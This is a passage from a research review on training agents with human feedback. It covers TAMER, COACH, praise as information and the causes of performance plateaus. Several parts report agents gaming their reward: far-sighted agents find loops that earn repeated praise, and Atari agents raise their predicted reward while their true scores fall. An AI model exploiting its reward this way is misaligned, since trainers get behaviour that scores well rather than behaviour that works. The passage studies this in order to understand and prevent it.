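The virtual dog experiment supports the idea that people's standards shift, but not that approval exactly equals the advantage. The advantage is zero when a dog repeats its usual behaviour, but people who had watched the alright dog take its detour twice gave average feedback of −18.3 when it took the detour again. They evidently also compared it with the behaviour they wanted. If trainers compare an agent with both its usual behaviour and the behaviour they want, praise may fade while punishment continues until the agent meets their standard. The plateau then depends on how high that standard is.

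The experiment also does not show whether people judging an action consider what the agent would do next or only what they would do themselves. If they consider the agent's behaviour, their feedback could support repeated rounds of improvement, as with the key and the gate, but otherwise the ceiling remains.

The choice of algorithm matters even if approval equals the advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues argued that COACH converges to a local optimum, but Shah and colleagues found that it can behave suboptimally with feedback based on the advantage, immediate reward or a target policy. They proposed an episodic version, E-COACH, and proved that it converges with all three types of feedback.

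### Praise as a message

Ho and colleagues found that people tend to use praise as a message that an action was right, not as a reward for the learner to collect. A learner that reads praise this way tries to infer the target policy π*, the behaviour the teacher wants. It applies Bayes' rule:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × the product of P(feedback | state, action, π*) over all past steps

Suppose a dog considers two target policies equally likely. Its last move was right under the first and wrong under the second. If trainers praise right moves 90 per cent of the time and wrong moves 10 per cent of the time, one instance of praise raises the probability of the first policy to 90 per cent. A second raises it to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 98.8 per cent. Further praise for the same move adds little information, so the dog has little reason to go back for more.

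A learner that tries to maximize total praise may do well at first and then get worse as it discovers loops of behavior that bring repeated praise, as the far-sighted Mountain Car agents did. A learner that treats praise as information about the target policy should improve until it follows that policy and then level off. TAMER is closer to the second kind because it ignores future praise, although it still treats the strength of the feedback as meaningful.

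A learner that reads messages is limited by the trainer's idea of good behaviour. It can surpass a clumsy trainer by carrying out that idea more precisely, but the feedback gives it no incentive to find a better plan. In the parcel example, a trainer who wants the robot to take the usual route would disapprove of every short cut, and the agent would settle at 15 minutes. The policy improvement theorem helps only if the trainer judges actions by their consequences rather than by whether they match a plan.

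Depending on the task, people probably reward either actions they would have chosen themselves or actions that turn out well. Some maze trainers described their strategies in ways that suggested they rewarded moves they would have made. In Bowling, trainers usually waited to see how many pins fell, so an unfamiliar throw could earn praise if it worked. Ho and colleagues studied tasks in which the teacher already had a target behaviour in mind, so their results don't show how people judge an action that turns out better than expected.

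### Causes that experiments have tested fairly directly

An experimenter can test a suspected cause of a plateau by removing it, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether performance rises. Few experiments do this cleanly. Among six possible causes, the evidence is strongest for exploited reward models, followed by wrong judgment and limited foresight. Stronger evidence for a cause does not mean that it occurs more often.

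**Exploited reward models.** When Ibarz and colleagues let people or programs keep correcting the reward model during training, agents did much better in three Atari games than new agents trained on a frozen model. The comparison is imperfect because the new agents started from scratch, but their predicted reward rose while their scores fell, which is direct evidence that they were exploiting the reward model.

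In the maze, far-sighted agents did much better when reaching the water returned them to the start, because finishing no longer cut off their praise. Knox and Stone recruited new trainers for this second experiment, so better trainers could also explain the gain. But better trainers should have helped the myopic agents too, which the change to the maze can't affect. Those agents' success rate was somewhat lower in the second experiment, though not significantly (p = 0.29), so better trainers are unlikely to explain the gain.

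These results don't explain the plateau in Tetris. A myopic agent may follow a mistaken prediction, but it doesn't plan a series of moves to collect future praise.

**Wrong or lenient judgment.** The best test is a control experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which a reward based on true correctness led to more correct answers. It doesn't show how much of the original problem came from people's judgments and how much from the reward model. In Mountain Car, agents trained by the best trainers outperformed those trained by the worst, but the trainers may have differed in timing and attention as well as judgment.

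Leniency is harder to separate from other errors. In the first maze experiment, only 7 of 42 trainers created no loops of net praise, and all seven gave less than 0.63 units of praise per unit of punishment. This shows how strict a trainer had to be to avoid loops, but Knox and Stone did not assign trainers to be strict or lenient. None of the experiments in the table raised trainers' standards while keeping their knowledge and the learner the same.

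**Limited foresight.** *RLHS* (2025) tested a way to reduce how much foresight people need when they judge an AI consultant's advice. Evaluators gave feedback after seeing a simulation of what might happen if someone followed the advice. Training on this feedback made the advice significantly more useful to users than training on immediate feedback did, while keeping user satisfaction high. The evidence comes from simulations of three consultancy tasks and from experiments with people.

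This suggests that limited foresight can hold back agents trained on human feedback, and that showing evaluators the consequences can help. Prediction is still necessary, but the simulator now has to do it. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough for long processes with many stages. A game of Tetris in which a poor placement matters thousands of pieces later would be a severe test.

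The Bowling results offer weaker support. Agents learned better with a credit window that suited trainers who waited for the pins to fall, but the window changed how the software used the trainers' judgments, not what the trainers could see.

### Causes with mixed evidence or no clean test

An agent can level off because its learner is too simple. The first Tetris plateau probably came more from TAMER's learning rule than from the form of its model, since cross-entropy search found far better weights for the same features. Later TAMER agents with more features did much better, but their training and testing also differed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the features alone.

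Warnell and colleagues think the original TAMER failed in Bowling because a linear model can't predict human reward well from raw pixels. That is plausible, but Deep TAMER also changed several other parts. A cleaner test would give both models the same encoded images, the same recorded feedback and the same number of updates.

An agent can level off because it explores too little. TAMER relies on disapproval to make the agent try something else, so the agent can stop exploring once it finds an action the trainer accepts. Suppose all predictions start at 0 in the parcel example, and the trainer mildly approves when the robot takes the usual way. The prediction for that action rises above 0, so the robot keeps taking it and never tries the short cut, even if the trainer would have preferred the short cut on seeing it.

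Methods also differ greatly in how much practice the agent gets. Warnell and colleagues estimate that learning from clip comparisons takes on the order of 10 million steps in a simulator. A 15-minute Deep TAMER session at 20 steps a second has about 18,000 steps. An agent trained live therefore has far fewer chances to show its trainer something new.

Ibarz and colleagues came closest to removing the obstacle of poor exploration when they added expert demonstrations in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents trained only on clip comparisons had made no progress. The demonstrations took the agent to new parts of the game, but they also taught it what to do there, so exploration may not explain the whole gain. None of the experiments with myopic agents trained only on approval varied exploration while keeping everything else the same.

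Of the explanations for the Tetris plateau, the one with the weakest support is that trainers stop giving feedback. When Li and colleagues persuaded people to give much more feedback, final scores did not rise significantly. The extra feedback may have been less careful, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from more good feedback.

Continued feedback matters more for far-sighted agents than for myopic ones, because it can correct a reward model that far-sighted agents would otherwise exploit. More feedback can improve a myopic agent only if the trainer still notices mistakes and the agent can correct them without getting worse at what it already does well.
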